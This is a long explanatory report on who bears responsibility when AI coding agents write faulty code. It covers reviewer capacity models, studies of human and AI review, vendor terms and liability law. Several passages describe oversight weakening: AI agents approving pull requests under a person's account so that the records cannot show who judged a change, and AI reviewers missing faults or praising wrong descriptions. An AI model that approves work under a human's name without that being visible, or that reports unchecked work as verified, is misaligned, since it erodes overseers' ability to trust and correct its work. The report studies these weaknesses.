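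*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that when clinicians carry the liability for an AI system's errors, its developers have no incentive to make it work better than profit requires. Professional regulators can remove a bad doctor, but nothing comparable exists for the developers. Vendors of coding tools face more pressure to improve, because their customers include programmers, who can often tell when a tool is poor and switch to another. That pressure is weaker if the customer's incident reports blame the reviewer and the person who chooses the tool never sees the fault.

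### Where the two concepts part

This comparison is an inference from Elish's and Davies's definitions. A moral crumple zone concerns who gets the blame, and an accountability sink concerns whether complaints reach anyone who can act on them. A sink can leave nobody to blame, while a crumple zone puts the blame on someone who deserves only part of it or none. In both cases the system's designer may carry on as before, either because no complaint arrives or because someone else has taken the blame.

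*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and drones in emergencies, draws part of this contrast by separating moral crumple zones from a "culpability gap", where no one can be blamed. But an accountability sink can also exist when someone is to blame, as when the hotel guest can't reach the manager who is to blame for the cut in cleaning staff.

Sustrik describes a sink with no crumple zone. A credit company printed clients' names on plastic cards with room for 24 characters. When employees noticed that some applicants had longer names, the business team chose to reject those applicants instead of redesigning the card. The applicants never learned why and had nobody to complain to, and no employee took the blame.

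The Uber crash is close to the reverse. The safety driver bore most of the legal blame, but the people who could change the system learned of the failure, and the company later changed its braking and crewing.

### How one approval can do both

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, treats the two problems as one pattern, which it calls "Kick the Can". Responsibility shifts to operators and users, while the system's complexity makes it hard to hold anyone else to account. A single code approval could have both effects at different times.

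Before the failure, the approval lets other people stop worrying. The requester submits 1,800 lines because somebody will read them, and the manager can tell customers that a person approves every change. Suppose the approver complains that three hours isn't enough. The manager sees that she approved all twelve pull requests last week and concludes that she had enough time. The approval process is then an accountability sink, because the approvals she gave under pressure become the reason for ignoring her complaint about a decision that directly affects her.

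After the double charge, the manager looks at the same record and finds the reviewer's name and the time she approved the change. If the inquiry stops there, the reviewer may be in a moral crumple zone as well.

Last week the company treated the reviewer's approval as evidence that she had checked the code properly, and now it uses the same approval as evidence that she hadn't, which is hard to reconcile. If an approval is good evidence of a proper check, the fault got through a proper check, and the company should look for the weakness in its process. If an approval is poor evidence, the people who relied on it also made a mistake.

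The company could reply that its approvals are generally reliable and that this one was careless. If so, much of the blame is fair. But the company would need to show that other reviewers, given the same change and the same 67 minutes, would probably have found the fault. Wascher's colleagues told reporters that what happened to her could have happened to any of them. If the approver's colleagues can honestly say the same, giving her a warning won't make the next billing change safer.

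## How much of an agent's change an approver can check

Whether other reviewers would have found the double charge depends on how fast they can check code and how fast it reaches them. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) model these two rates in *The Responsibility Vacuum* and conclude that once changes arrive fast enough, nobody can be individually responsible for approving them.

### Authority without capacity

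Their model separates the authority a decision-maker needs from the capacity they need. Authority is the formal right to make a decision, which the organisation recognises whether or not the person understands the decision. Capacity is the ability to understand, in the time available, what the decision will do and how it could go wrong, well enough to justify holding that person responsible. It depends on time, attention and access to the code and its background, so even an expert can lack it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity.

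The definition requires one person to both understand a change and have the authority to approve it. The colleague who requested the billing change might have understood it perfectly, but if only the approver could let it in and she didn't understand it, the definition counts this as a vacuum. This seems too strict for two people who sit near each other, because he could have explained the change to her.

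G is the number of decisions needing approval that arrive in a given period, and H is the number that one person can meaningfully verify in that period. Noticing that the automated checks passed doesn't count as verifying. While G is no greater than H, the reviewer can examine every change. When G exceeds H by a large enough factor, which Romanchuk and Bondar call τ (so when G > τH), the time per change falls below the minimum needed to understand it. Approval then becomes "ritual review", in which the reviewer still approves or rejects changes, but the choice no longer depends on understanding them. Romanchuk and Bondar describe this shift as sudden rather than gradual.

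A company can raise G by running more agents at once, while H grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers. So a large enough volume of work will overwhelm any team. The conclusion also assumes three conditions that companies can alter: every change needs its own human approval, nobody owns a batch of changes or the system as a whole, and the company rewards speed over depth.

Suppose, for illustration, that the approver at the subscription company can properly check 400 lines an hour. In three hours she can check 1,200 lines, a quarter of the 4,800 waiting. The twelve pull requests average 400 lines each, so she has time for about three of average size.

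The billing change is 1,800 lines, much larger than average, and would take her four and a half hours to review. In 67 minutes she could check about 450 lines, a quarter of it. If she had spent the whole week's review time on it, she would still have had a third left to read.

Even at 800 lines an hour, she could properly check only half the code. She would need to read 1,600 lines an hour to check all of it. If she read more slowly than that and approved all twelve pull requests, she approved some code she had not properly checked.

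Whether she had reached ritual review depends on τ. If τ is two, she was well past the threshold, and if it is five, she had not reached it. Romanchuk and Bondar say their argument needs only the existence of a threshold, not its value. The existence of a threshold supports the claim that some volume of work would overwhelm any reviewer, which is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish whether a particular approver was overwhelmed.

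### Problems with the model

Romanchuk and Bondar present no measurements, and their examples are schematic. They say that the vacuum follows from their assumptions and doesn't require empirical validation. Their conclusion therefore depends on those assumptions, and the sudden switch is the most doubtful of them.

Suppose a reviewer has three hours for twelve changes, each of which takes an hour to understand. If she divides her time evenly, she spends 15 minutes on each and may understand none of them. If she reads three properly and skims or postpones the other nine, she understands a quarter. If the queue then grows to fifteen, she understands a fifth, so her coverage declines gradually. It would drop suddenly only if she spread her attention evenly, which sensible reviewers don't do.

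But this reply helps the approver only if she can tell which three changes matter. A billing change obviously deserves close reading, but a small edit to a shared configuration file might look harmless and do just as much damage.

The model also covers only decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong. Romanchuk and Bondar include merges among these, but if a company can withdraw a change before it does much harm, the model may not cover much of what its reviewers approve.

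Their most surprising claim is that adding automated checks makes the problem worse. Green ticks take seconds to read and the code takes hours, so reviewers under pressure turn to the ticks. Over time they also get out of the habit of reading the code, which lowers H itself.

This could well happen with checks that reveal little. But a test that sends the same payment twice and checks that only one charge results would have caught the billing fault even if the approver had read nothing. Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that she still wouldn't have understood what she approved. That is true, and it matters for whether she should be held responsible, but customers would still have been charged only once. A good test also lets her use her limited time to inspect what the test doesn't cover. So an extra check widens the gap when reviewers treat it as permission to skip the code, but can narrow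 it when they know exactly which part of the inspection it replaces.

At Bashi AI, a script submitted approvals through Manji's account whenever an agent had done its own review and every check on the latest revision had passed. Another script, used for merging, once recorded failed checks as passing. A reviewer who relied on that result would have been wrong because of an error in the merge script, not in the code or the tests.

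### Review before coding agents

Older research suggests that human review never caught nearly every defect, so losing review capacity would do less harm than if it had. Farrag and Saber summarise the main findings. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft into nine categories. Code improvements, such as making code more readable, were the largest category reported, with 29% of comments, and defects came fourth, with 14%. Czerwonka and colleagues reported that about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect and at least half concerned maintainability. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites the same 15% figure in discussing whether teams should always make a change wait for its review.

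These percentages describe what reviewers commented on and don't measure the share of defects they caught. Fifteen comments about defects could mean that reviewers found fifteen of sixteen defects or fifteen of two hundred. The percentages do suggest that reviewers spent most of their effort on things other than defects.

Review still seems to have helped. McIntosh and colleagues studied three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, and found more defects after release in components where reviewers had participated little, for example by approving changes without discussion. Those components may also have been neglected in other ways, which could explain part of the link. Even so, the finding is a reason not to conclude from the Microsoft figures that reading code is pointless.

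So an employer who treats a missed fault as proof of careless review applies a standard that ordinary reviewers probably didn't meet when colleagues wrote all the code.

### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on what happens when G rises comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company gave the researchers its records but took no part in the analysis.

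By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company also had more contributors, so the total volume had tripled. The number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The median change had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
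| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This is the closest thing to a measurement of H, since the amount of commented review stayed about the same as the work grew, much as Romanchuk and Bondar assume.

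This evidence fits the predicted sudden switch less well. The load on each reviewer doubled and the share of changes with a human comment fell by nearly half, as would happen if reviewers spread the same amount of careful review over twice as many changes. Perhaps the company had not reached the threshold. Comments are also a crude measure of care, since a reviewer can understand a change completely and have nothing to say, or can skim it and comment on a variable name.

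About half of all pull requests received silent approval before agents wrote most of the code, so coding agents did not introduce the practice.

Human review fell while automated review rose, which is consistent with the claim about automated checks. But the company was also tripling its volume, and late in the period it deliberately began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues therefore can't say how much human review would have declined without the extra tools.

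### What flat revert rates can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because something went wrong. As human reviewers commented less, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and a developer's share did not rise after they started using AI. If reviewers had been holding back a lot of broken code, reverts should have risen sharply. The company merged 85% of pull requests at the end, down from 91% before, which He and colleagues treat as nearly flat.

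The researchers also checked whether AI-authored changes were followed by quick repairs. In the week or two after such a change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The data didn't show which files each change touched, so they call this result suggestive.

These findings are fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and against the view that less reading must quickly cause more breakage. But they don't show that the missing human review was worthless. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or developers may have given agents the safer tasks. He and colleagues warn about the second possibility, because the company decided which changes to label as AI-authored.

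A revert rate also misses many failures. It leaves out faults that a team corrects with a new pull request and faults that nobody has noticed yet, and some faults take months to appear. It also counts every revert equally, whether the fault was a misaligned button or a mistaken charge to thousands of customers, so the rate can stay flat while the worst failures become more severe.

If the share of changes that fail stays the same while the total grows, more changes also fail. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4. The company may still benefit, since output rose by a factor of 1.8 on the same estimate. This is less good for an approver who answers personally for each failed change, because she now approves twice as many changes.

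### Approvals on public projects

Public GitHub projects provide larger samples but much less information about the people involved. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues started with 11,048 closed pull requests from five coding agents, in projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They removed those that only bots had reviewed, which left 9,799, and read 717 of them closely.

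Of the 364 merged changes examined, 288 (79%) showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or made one. In 28, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer added corrections directly. The record for the other 20 was unclear.

Here too, a reviewer may have read a change carefully and said nothing, so the 79% is not necessarily a rate of rubber-stamping. The figure also varied widely between agents. People had visibly intervened in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged changes but in only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Peralta and colleagues attribute much of this variation to differences between projects, some of which have stricter checks and expect several rounds of revision.

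Rejections are also an unclear measure of what reviewers catch. Of the 353 rejected changes, 36% had a visible technical failure. Another 31% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no recorded reason.

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) similarly reports that only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent-written pull requests (22%) had review comments. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that human review comments per line of code had declined in leading open-source AI projects as output grew. The rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of agents.

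Other results point the opposite way. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those written by people, though they merged faster. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same developer and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

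Part of the conflict may come from averages, because a few long discussions can raise the mean even when most changes receive no comment. The kind of comment also matters. In the projects that *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* examined, about 26% of people's review comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. A reviewer can write an instruction such as "Fix the failing test" without reading the code.

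There is also evidence that people choose which changes to review. Agarwal and colleagues found that, among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of changes that restructured existing code and 25% of bug fixes. The rate hardly varied by type for human-written changes. This pattern resembles the reviewer who reads three changes properly and approves the others without doing so. It is a reasonable way to use limited time, although a weak test can later give a reviewer false confidence.

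Reviewers don't always choose well what to check. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people contributed with AI help, those responsible for little or none of the project's code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. When they worked without AI, they waited longer than core members. Their AI-assisted changes may have been simpler. If not, reviewers were giving less scrutiny to contributors who knew less about the code.

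### Faults that reading a diff won't reveal

An approver's capacity to check a change also depends on the kind of fault. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for new functions that did the same job as code already in the project but were worded differently. It used a language model to represent each function's meaning as a list of numbers, compared every new function with all the existing ones, and scored each pull request by its closest match. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, where a higher score means more duplication.

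That result comes from 617 pull requests in one project. In a wider set of 3,858, comments on agents' changes expressed less anger and disgust than comments on people's. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. They may be right, but reviewers can be both polite and careful, and the researchers didn't check whether reviewers had noticed the duplicates. Their emotion classifier was also trained on general English, so it may misread technical discussion.

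The duplication itself is more useful for judging the approver, because a diff shows the new function but not the old one it repeats. Suppose the subscription company already had a payment function that refused to charge the same invoice twice, and the agent wrote a new one without that safeguard. To find the fault, she would have to know that the older function existed or search for it. At 400 lines an hour she might have time to read the diff, but that estimate doesn't cover exploring the rest of the billing service.

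Both engineers Manji surveyed at Bashi AI said that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. Two people at one firm can't establish a general rule. But if they are right, a reviewer who has run a billing service for years may find a problem in ten minutes that a faster reader would miss in an hour. A company that assigned reviews to whoever was free would then be wasting some of its capacity to review code.

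### Whether AI reviewers raise capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar concede that better tools may move the threshold but deny that they can remove it. The billing approver would have to work four times as fast to clear her queue. If an AI reviewer did 40% of her work on every line, she could check 2,000 lines in three hours instead of 1,200, but demand would still be 2.4 times her capacity.

Estimates of how many problems AI review tools find vary widely between benchmarks. According to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), individual tools found 20–32% of the problems in one code review benchmark, and four tools together found 41.5%. On another benchmark, the strongest tool reached 73–77%. A company would therefore have to test a tool on past faults in the company's own code before relaxing human review.

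Wrong comments reduce the time an AI reviewer saves, because someone has to read and dismiss them. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li et al., 2026) cites a study of more than 31,000 exchanges with one AI reviewer, CodeRabbit. Developers in the study rejected 56.3% of its reviews, mainly because of false alarms, redundant suggestions and misunderstandings of what they wanted.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether AI systems could spot incorrect review comments. The best general-purpose model they tried missed 79% of them, and a model they trained for the task missed 62%. The researchers made most of the incorrect comments by altering correct ones, so the results may not carry over exactly to mistakes that tools make themselves. Newer models may also do better. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a second AI reviewer will catch the first one's mistakes.

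AI reviewers did worst on questions that no test could settle. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* is about instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a particular project. Three AI reviewers with access to each whole project found between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. In one case, a file mentioned a folder that didn't exist, and the AI reviewer praised the file for describing the folders correctly.

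People often missed these files too. Of 2,870 pull requests that changed one, only 28% received a comment raising a real concern about it, and about a third had comments only on the code. Instruction files are an unusual case, and the same tools do far better on ordinary code. But an approver faces similar questions about code whenever she has to decide whether a change should exist. For example, whether to retry a payment after a timeout is partly a business decision, so she can't settle it by checking that the tests pass.

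### Too little time or too much trust

A reviewer with plenty of time could still miss a fault because she trusts the agent. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without checking it enough. Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish it from their own argument, which is that even a perfectly vigilant reviewer would have to rely on automated signals when work far exceeds capacity.

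The approver's share of the blame depends partly on why she skimmed the billing change. If she skimmed it because she had only 67 minutes, the people who set her hours share the responsibility. If she had a free afternoon and skimmed it because the agent's last fifty changes had been fine, more of the fault is hers, though her employer could have warned her about the risk.

Studies of public projects can't separate these explanations, because they don't record how much time the reviewer had or which faults were there to find. Researchers could run a better test by giving reviewers ample time and code with known faults, and telling half of them that a colleague wrote it and the other half that an agent did. If the second group found fewer faults, lack of time couldn't be the reason.

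*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action that agents ask permission to take while they work. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without looking closely. Those who reviewed code carefully were no less likely to do so. Developers who gave agents more independence tended to approve more actions unexamined, and they didn't report using more safeguards.

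These are self-reports about actions during the work, not about finished pull requests, and the associations were weak to moderate. The findings apply most directly to requesters, who see the permission prompts. A colleague who later approves the result might assume that the requester watched the agent closely, but the survey is some reason to doubt that.

One older finding supports holding reviewers to account. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A rule like "You merged it, you own it" might therefore make an approver more careful, but it can't give her more time to review.

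Approvers' capacity to check changes may also shrink over time. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers used AI while learning a new programming library. On average, using AI impaired their understanding, code reading and debugging without making them significantly more efficient. The results give some support to Bainbridge's worry about operators who never learned to run the process by hand. They don't show that experienced reviewers lose their skills, because the participants were still learning the library.

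### Reviewers who can't keep up and authors who don't check

The person who submits the code can also cause a low rate of careful review. Greiler's *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review* distinguishes two failures that look alike in the records. Her account rests mainly on more than ten years of advising companies on code review and on what developers have told her.

In "code review surrender", reviewers still think review matters but can't keep up, so they approve changes after a quick look or let them through unread. Greiler calls this a failure of capacity and stresses that it can happen in good teams, even when authors have checked their own code. The reviewer still has to work out what the change is for and what it might affect.

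"Code review exploitation" is a failure of responsibility in which an author submits work without having tried to understand or verify it. The reviewer becomes the first person to examine the work seriously, so she does the author's job as well as her own. Greiler also uses the term for the reviewer's feeling of being exploited, which can arise even when the author did check the work but left no credible sign of it.

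Reviewers could once assume that an author had thought about the problem, because writing code took longer than reading it. An agent can now produce 1,800 lines from a short request, so the size of a change is weak evidence of how much thought anyone gave it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), based on a survey of 239 practitioners, argues that projects should make the evidence behind a generated change visible before a reviewer spends time on it.

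Greiler quotes telemetry from companies that sell or use development tools, including a report that pull requests merged without review had risen by about 31%. She warns that commercial incentives and the choice of customers may affect such figures. The independent study by He and colleagues is safer to rely on, but neither source can distinguish surrender from exploitation, because a silent approval looks the same in both cases.

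In the billing case, the approver's three hours and 4,800 lines are enough to explain surrender. Whether there was also exploitation depends on what the colleague who assigned the change to the agent did before submitting it. If he had read the code, tried a slow payment and written down what happened, the approver could have spent her 67 minutes on the parts he was unsure about. If he submitted it unread, he left her to start from the beginning.

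Exploitation can also lead to surrender. Greiler argues that reviewers who feel exploited stop reviewing carefully. Telling the reviewer that she owns whatever she merges addresses her part of the problem but not the author's, which the team would address by asking him to explain the retry logic in his own words before anyone else opens the change.

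## Where contracts, law and platform records place responsibility

The subscription company could try to recover the cost of refunding the customers who paid twice, either from the vendor whose agent wrote the faulty code or from the people who let the change through. The company's contract with the vendor governs a claim against the vendor. A claim against an employee who approved the change depends on employment law and the company's own rules, because that employee usually has no contract with the vendor.

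### What vendors leave with their customers

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Google and Cursor. Vendors generally give users any rights the vendors have in the generated code. They also make users responsible for the code's correctness, its legality and the consequences of using it. OpenAI, for example, tells users that they own the output and must evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate.

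GitHub's *Terms of Service* make the user responsible for "reviewing, testing, and validating any Output before use". If the user builds the output into a product and somebody sues GitHub over it, the user must cover GitHub's costs. Treude found similar clauses in JetBrains's and Replit's terms. So a user whose agent makes a mistake may have to bear their own loss and pay some of the vendor's.

Vendors also cap their liability. Cursor's *Terms of Service* limit the company's total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months. A developer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120, even if the fault cost her thousands. The terms also exclude lost profits.

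Treude objects that these documents treat delegating work to an agent as just another way of using a tool. Under the terms, someone who gives an agent a task in the evening and finds forty changed files in the morning is as responsible for the code as someone who saw a suggested line and accepted it. He thinks this makes sense for a closely supervised assistant but is less sure about agents that work alone.

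Vendors have a reasonable defence. They can't see how a customer's billing system should behave, they don't decide how many hours the customer spends on review, and a vendor that charges $20 a month can't insure every business its customers run. But a vendor knows more than any single customer about how often its agent makes a particular kind of mistake, and a $120 cap on liability gives it little financial reason to act on that knowledge.

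### The "user" is usually a company

Treude looked mainly at the terms an individual accepts when opening an account, but different documents often apply at work. For example, under Cursor's individual terms, an employee whose company has signed a master agreement uses the product under that agreement instead.

Cursor's *Master Services Agreement* is between Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, and the customer organisation. (Its web page now has a notice that Cursor has become Grok Build, but the text still names Anysphere.) The agreement makes the organisation responsible for how its "Authorized Users", who include employees and contractors, use the tool and its suggestions. The organisation must also evaluate the risks of relying on those suggestions. The *Enterprise Terms of Service* of Cognition, the vendor of the coding agent Devin, likewise make the customer responsible for everything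 its authorised users do with the service.

The master agreement gives the organisation some protection that individuals don't get. Anysphere promises that the service will work substantially as its documentation describes, and that it will defend the customer against claims that a suggestion infringes someone's intellectual property. Neither promise would obviously help with the double charge, because the documentation contains no promise of correct code and a double charge doesn't infringe anyone's intellectual property.

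Farrag and Saber found that GitHub places an express duty on individual users to review, test or validate output, but they found no such duty in three documents that govern companies with volume licences. They warn against reading much into this, because the general law can impose a duty that no contract mentions. They also hadn't retrieved the Microsoft terms that one of the documents refers to. Anthropic includes the duty in both its consumer and commercial terms.

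The contracts are limited evidence about moral crumple zones, because Elish's concept applies to a person and the party left with the risk is often a company with lawyers and a choice of suppliers. Farrag and Saber see a risk of a moral crumple zone when the agent acts and the user bears the consequences. But they acknowledge that the user is ordinarily an organisation, so the terms don't identify an individual who takes the blame.

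The person who approved the billing change may not count as a user of the agent, because her colleague gave it the task and she might only have opened the finished pull request on GitHub. If the vendor's terms require anyone to check the agent's work, that duty falls on the company, which has to decide which of its people will do it.

### Whether a check is compulsory, and who performs it

A preprint by Farrag and Saber, in its second version, compares those contractual duties with what the products enforce. In August 2026 they archived 121 items, including some duplicates, that covered the documentation for four coding agents (GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), GitHub's controls on pull requests, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They then followed a change through nine steps, from assigning the task to deploying the code.

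They first sorted checks on a single scale, as compulsory, recommended or absent. A Cursor product that approves pull requests didn't fit, because it was a compulsory check that no person performed. So they asked whether each mechanism stops the work until the check is done and, separately, whether a person does the check.

| | A person makes the check | Software makes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Work stops until the check is made | Required approvals from reviewers | Required tests; Cursor's approval of changes below a chosen risk level |
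| Work can continue without it | Advice to review before merging | AI reviewers that comment but can't block a merge |

Both answers matter to an approver. An employer that says "a person must approve every change" is describing the top-left cell of the table. If the employer has only advised staff to review changes, a check may be missing because the employer never turned on the rule.

Of 18 mechanisms classified in detail, 15 stopped the work. But for 13 of those 15, the vendor's documentation describes how to turn the mechanism on or off, or how to let somebody bypass it. For instance, GitHub's required approvals apply only where a team has configured them. A second coder who hadn't seen the first coder's labels agreed on 23 of 25 decisions. That is encouraging, but those decisions covered only 13 items, and no second coder did a blind check of the default settings.

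The four products handle merging differently. GitHub's documentation says its agent can't approve or merge its own pull request. In one of its modes, Claude Code blocks the merging of any pull request that no human has approved, unless a person overrides the block. Devin's documentation recommends human review but doesn't require it, and Cursor offers a product that can approve pull requests.

Even a compulsory human check may require very little. GitHub requires a person to approve an agent's automated checks before they run, but Farrag and Saber point out that the user can click through this step without reading the code. The approval can show that a person was there, but the individual terms require the user to review, test and validate.

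### When the product gives the approval

Cursor's terms for individual users make the user "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions". *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Cursor added the clause on bearing risks in a June 2025 update. The company now sells a product that can evaluate and approve pull requests.

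Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes how an AI agent can approve pull requests. When somebody opens one, the agent rates its risk, reads any policy files the team has written and considers findings from Cursor's other AI reviewers. The agent can approve the change if it meets the team's criteria and its risk doesn't exceed the team's maximum. It won't approve if one of those reviewers has reported a finding that needs a human. Cursor adds that the product "does not replace a full code review".

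Some details affect who made the decision. If the team writes no instructions of its own, the agent uses criteria that Cursor manages. If another AI reviewer hasn't started or has skipped the latest revision, the agent decides without that reviewer's findings. By default, a finished run reports a successful status check even when the agent has declined to approve, and a hurried colleague might mistake the green tick for approval.

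A company can be responsible for evaluating code and still delegate the evaluation to a tool, just as it can be responsible for its accounts and hire an accountant. Farrag and Saber don't claim that this contradicts the terms, but they object that GitHub's record looks the same whether a person or the tool formed the judgement behind the approval. The organisation's audit log has a field that marks some events as an AI agent's, but they found no page confirming that it would mark approvals from Cursor's product, which can run under the account of the person who configured it.

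The delegation argument is sound for a company that set its own limits and tested them on past changes. It is weaker for a team that turned the product on and accepted the vendor's criteria, because the vendor then wrote the agent, the reviewer and the standard the reviewer applies, while the customer is still responsible for the evaluation.

GitHub announced its optional Copilot approvals on 1 September 2026, sixteen days after Farrag and Saber collected their documents. Administrators can limit Copilot's approvals to changes in particular files, and a new commit cancels its approval. Smaller vendors also offer automatic approval. cubic's *Auto approval* includes a "shadow" setting, which shows what the tool would have approved without approving anything. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* recommends the beta feature only for low-risk changes.

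If one of these tools had approved the billing change, no human reviewer would have judged it, and an inquiry would have to look at whoever turned the tool on and set the maximum risk it could approve. That seems better than looking at a reviewer, because this person had time to think about a decision that covered hundreds of changes. But they might not be a manager. On Cursor's Team plans, every team member can create and edit the approval agent, so a junior developer could set the rule for everybody's code.

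Copilot's assessments may also affect people who keep approving changes themselves. Every Copilot review now indicates whether the pull request seems ready to approve, even where Copilot can't approve it. If the approver accepts the billing change after Copilot marks it as not ready, her employer has a written warning that she ignored. If Copilot marks it as ready, she can point to that, but GitHub's terms don't make GitHub responsible for the advice.

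### What the records can prove

Farrag and Saber found no record in the documentation they read that anyone had carried out the duty to verify. The records show only that somebody submitted a review or merged a change.

It is easy to claim wrongly that something is missing. The first version of the study's analysis made eight claims that a vendor had not documented something, and other readers who rechecked the pages refuted five. The broader finding about verification survived their check, but it concerns four products on one date. A company could keep better records of its own, for example by asking reviewers to write down what they tested.

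Farrag and Saber report that GitHub's audit log records the submission of a review but not whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented, and that GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days. They conclude that the published record couldn't show seven months later who had endorsed a change. This conclusion seems too strong, because a pull request's own page normally lists its reviews and marks which were approvals, and that page doesn't disappear after 180 days.

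A reviewer's approval can also apply to code she never saw. Teams on GitHub can set a pull request to merge automatically once it has the required approvals and passing checks. Suppose she approves the billing change on Tuesday, and the agent rewrites the retry code on Wednesday, before the last check has finished. GitHub has settings that would cancel her approval or require a new one, but Farrag and Saber infer that both are off by default. If they are off, the rewritten code could merge under her earlier approval.

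An employer who wants to discipline a reviewer should check which revision she approved before asking how carefully she read it. A one-sentence note on what she tried also gives the reviewer something to show if the change later fails, and lets her colleagues see what nobody has tried yet.

### What employers write down

Whether responsibility passes from the company to the person who approved the code depends on workplace rules, which are often internal. Google's published guide to code review, which predates coding agents, gives a reviewer "ownership and responsibility" over the code she is reviewing. Google also asks for blameless postmortems, so an employer can assign ownership without promising punishment.

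At Anthropic, engineers are responsible for final approval, but people read only part of the code. An engineer there can't reasonably be at fault merely for not having read a change, though she might be at fault for sending a critical change through the wrong review process.

Cursor's *Assign PR reviewers* is a set of written instructions for an agent that approves pull requests. The agent should approve very low-risk changes, and low-risk ones unless something is unclear. It should send medium-risk changes to reviewers and somewhat riskier ones to experts. It must not approve a change if the rules require review by the people who own that part of the code. The instructions mention the security team at Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, which suggests that the company wrote them for its own code. They specify who should review a change, but not who is responsible if the agent wrongly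 rates it as low risk.

Whether a warning for the double charge is fair could depend on the wording of such policies. If the subscription company's policy defines approval as "I have read and understood every line", the approver broke it when she accepted the billing change. But in the hours she had, she could have followed it only by leaving most of the queue unapproved. If the policy defines approval as "I have checked the riskiest parts and see no reason to stop this", she may have complied fully.

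The vendor's terms require the company to check the output, but the company decides who does the checking. It could have the requester test the change before submitting it, or pay another team to write tests for billing. The terms may tempt the company to choose the stricter wording, but management is responsible for the decision to give the approver the whole duty.

### When the employer pays

The customers who paid twice have a contract with the company, so they can demand their money back without showing that anybody was careless. The approver's conduct does not affect what they are owed.

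Some software faults can lead to claims outside a contract, for example if a faulty update injures somebody. In England and other common-law countries, vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. This would normally cover a reviewer's honest mistake in approving code, because approving code is part of the reviewer's work even when it is done badly.

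An employer may avoid vicarious liability when an employee causes harm deliberately. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had leaked the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. The same reasoning might cover an approver who knowingly let in malicious code to hurt her employer, but it would not cover one who only skimmed the diff.

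Vicarious liability lets the injured person sue the employer as well, but it doesn't remove the employee's own liability. Claimants have good reason to pursue the company, which has more money and usually insurance. English courts are also reluctant to hold an employee personally liable to a stranger for purely financial losses unless she herself took on a responsibility to that person. Customers who don't know the approver's name would struggle to show that she did.

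A company that pays a claim has a legal route to recover the money from the reviewer, but employers rarely have much to gain from using it. In *Lister v Romford Ice*, a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer compensated the father and then sued the son in the company's name. In 1957 the House of Lords allowed it to recover the money. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully.

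When an employee causes a loss at work, German labour courts divide it between employee and employer according to fault. A slightly negligent employee generally pays nothing, an ordinarily negligent one may pay a share, and a grossly negligent one may have to pay most or all of it. The courts also consider how risky the work was and whether the employer could have insured against the loss. Under this approach, the approver's workload would be legally as well as morally relevant.

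### Defective software under EU law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Products released earlier remain under the 1985 rules.

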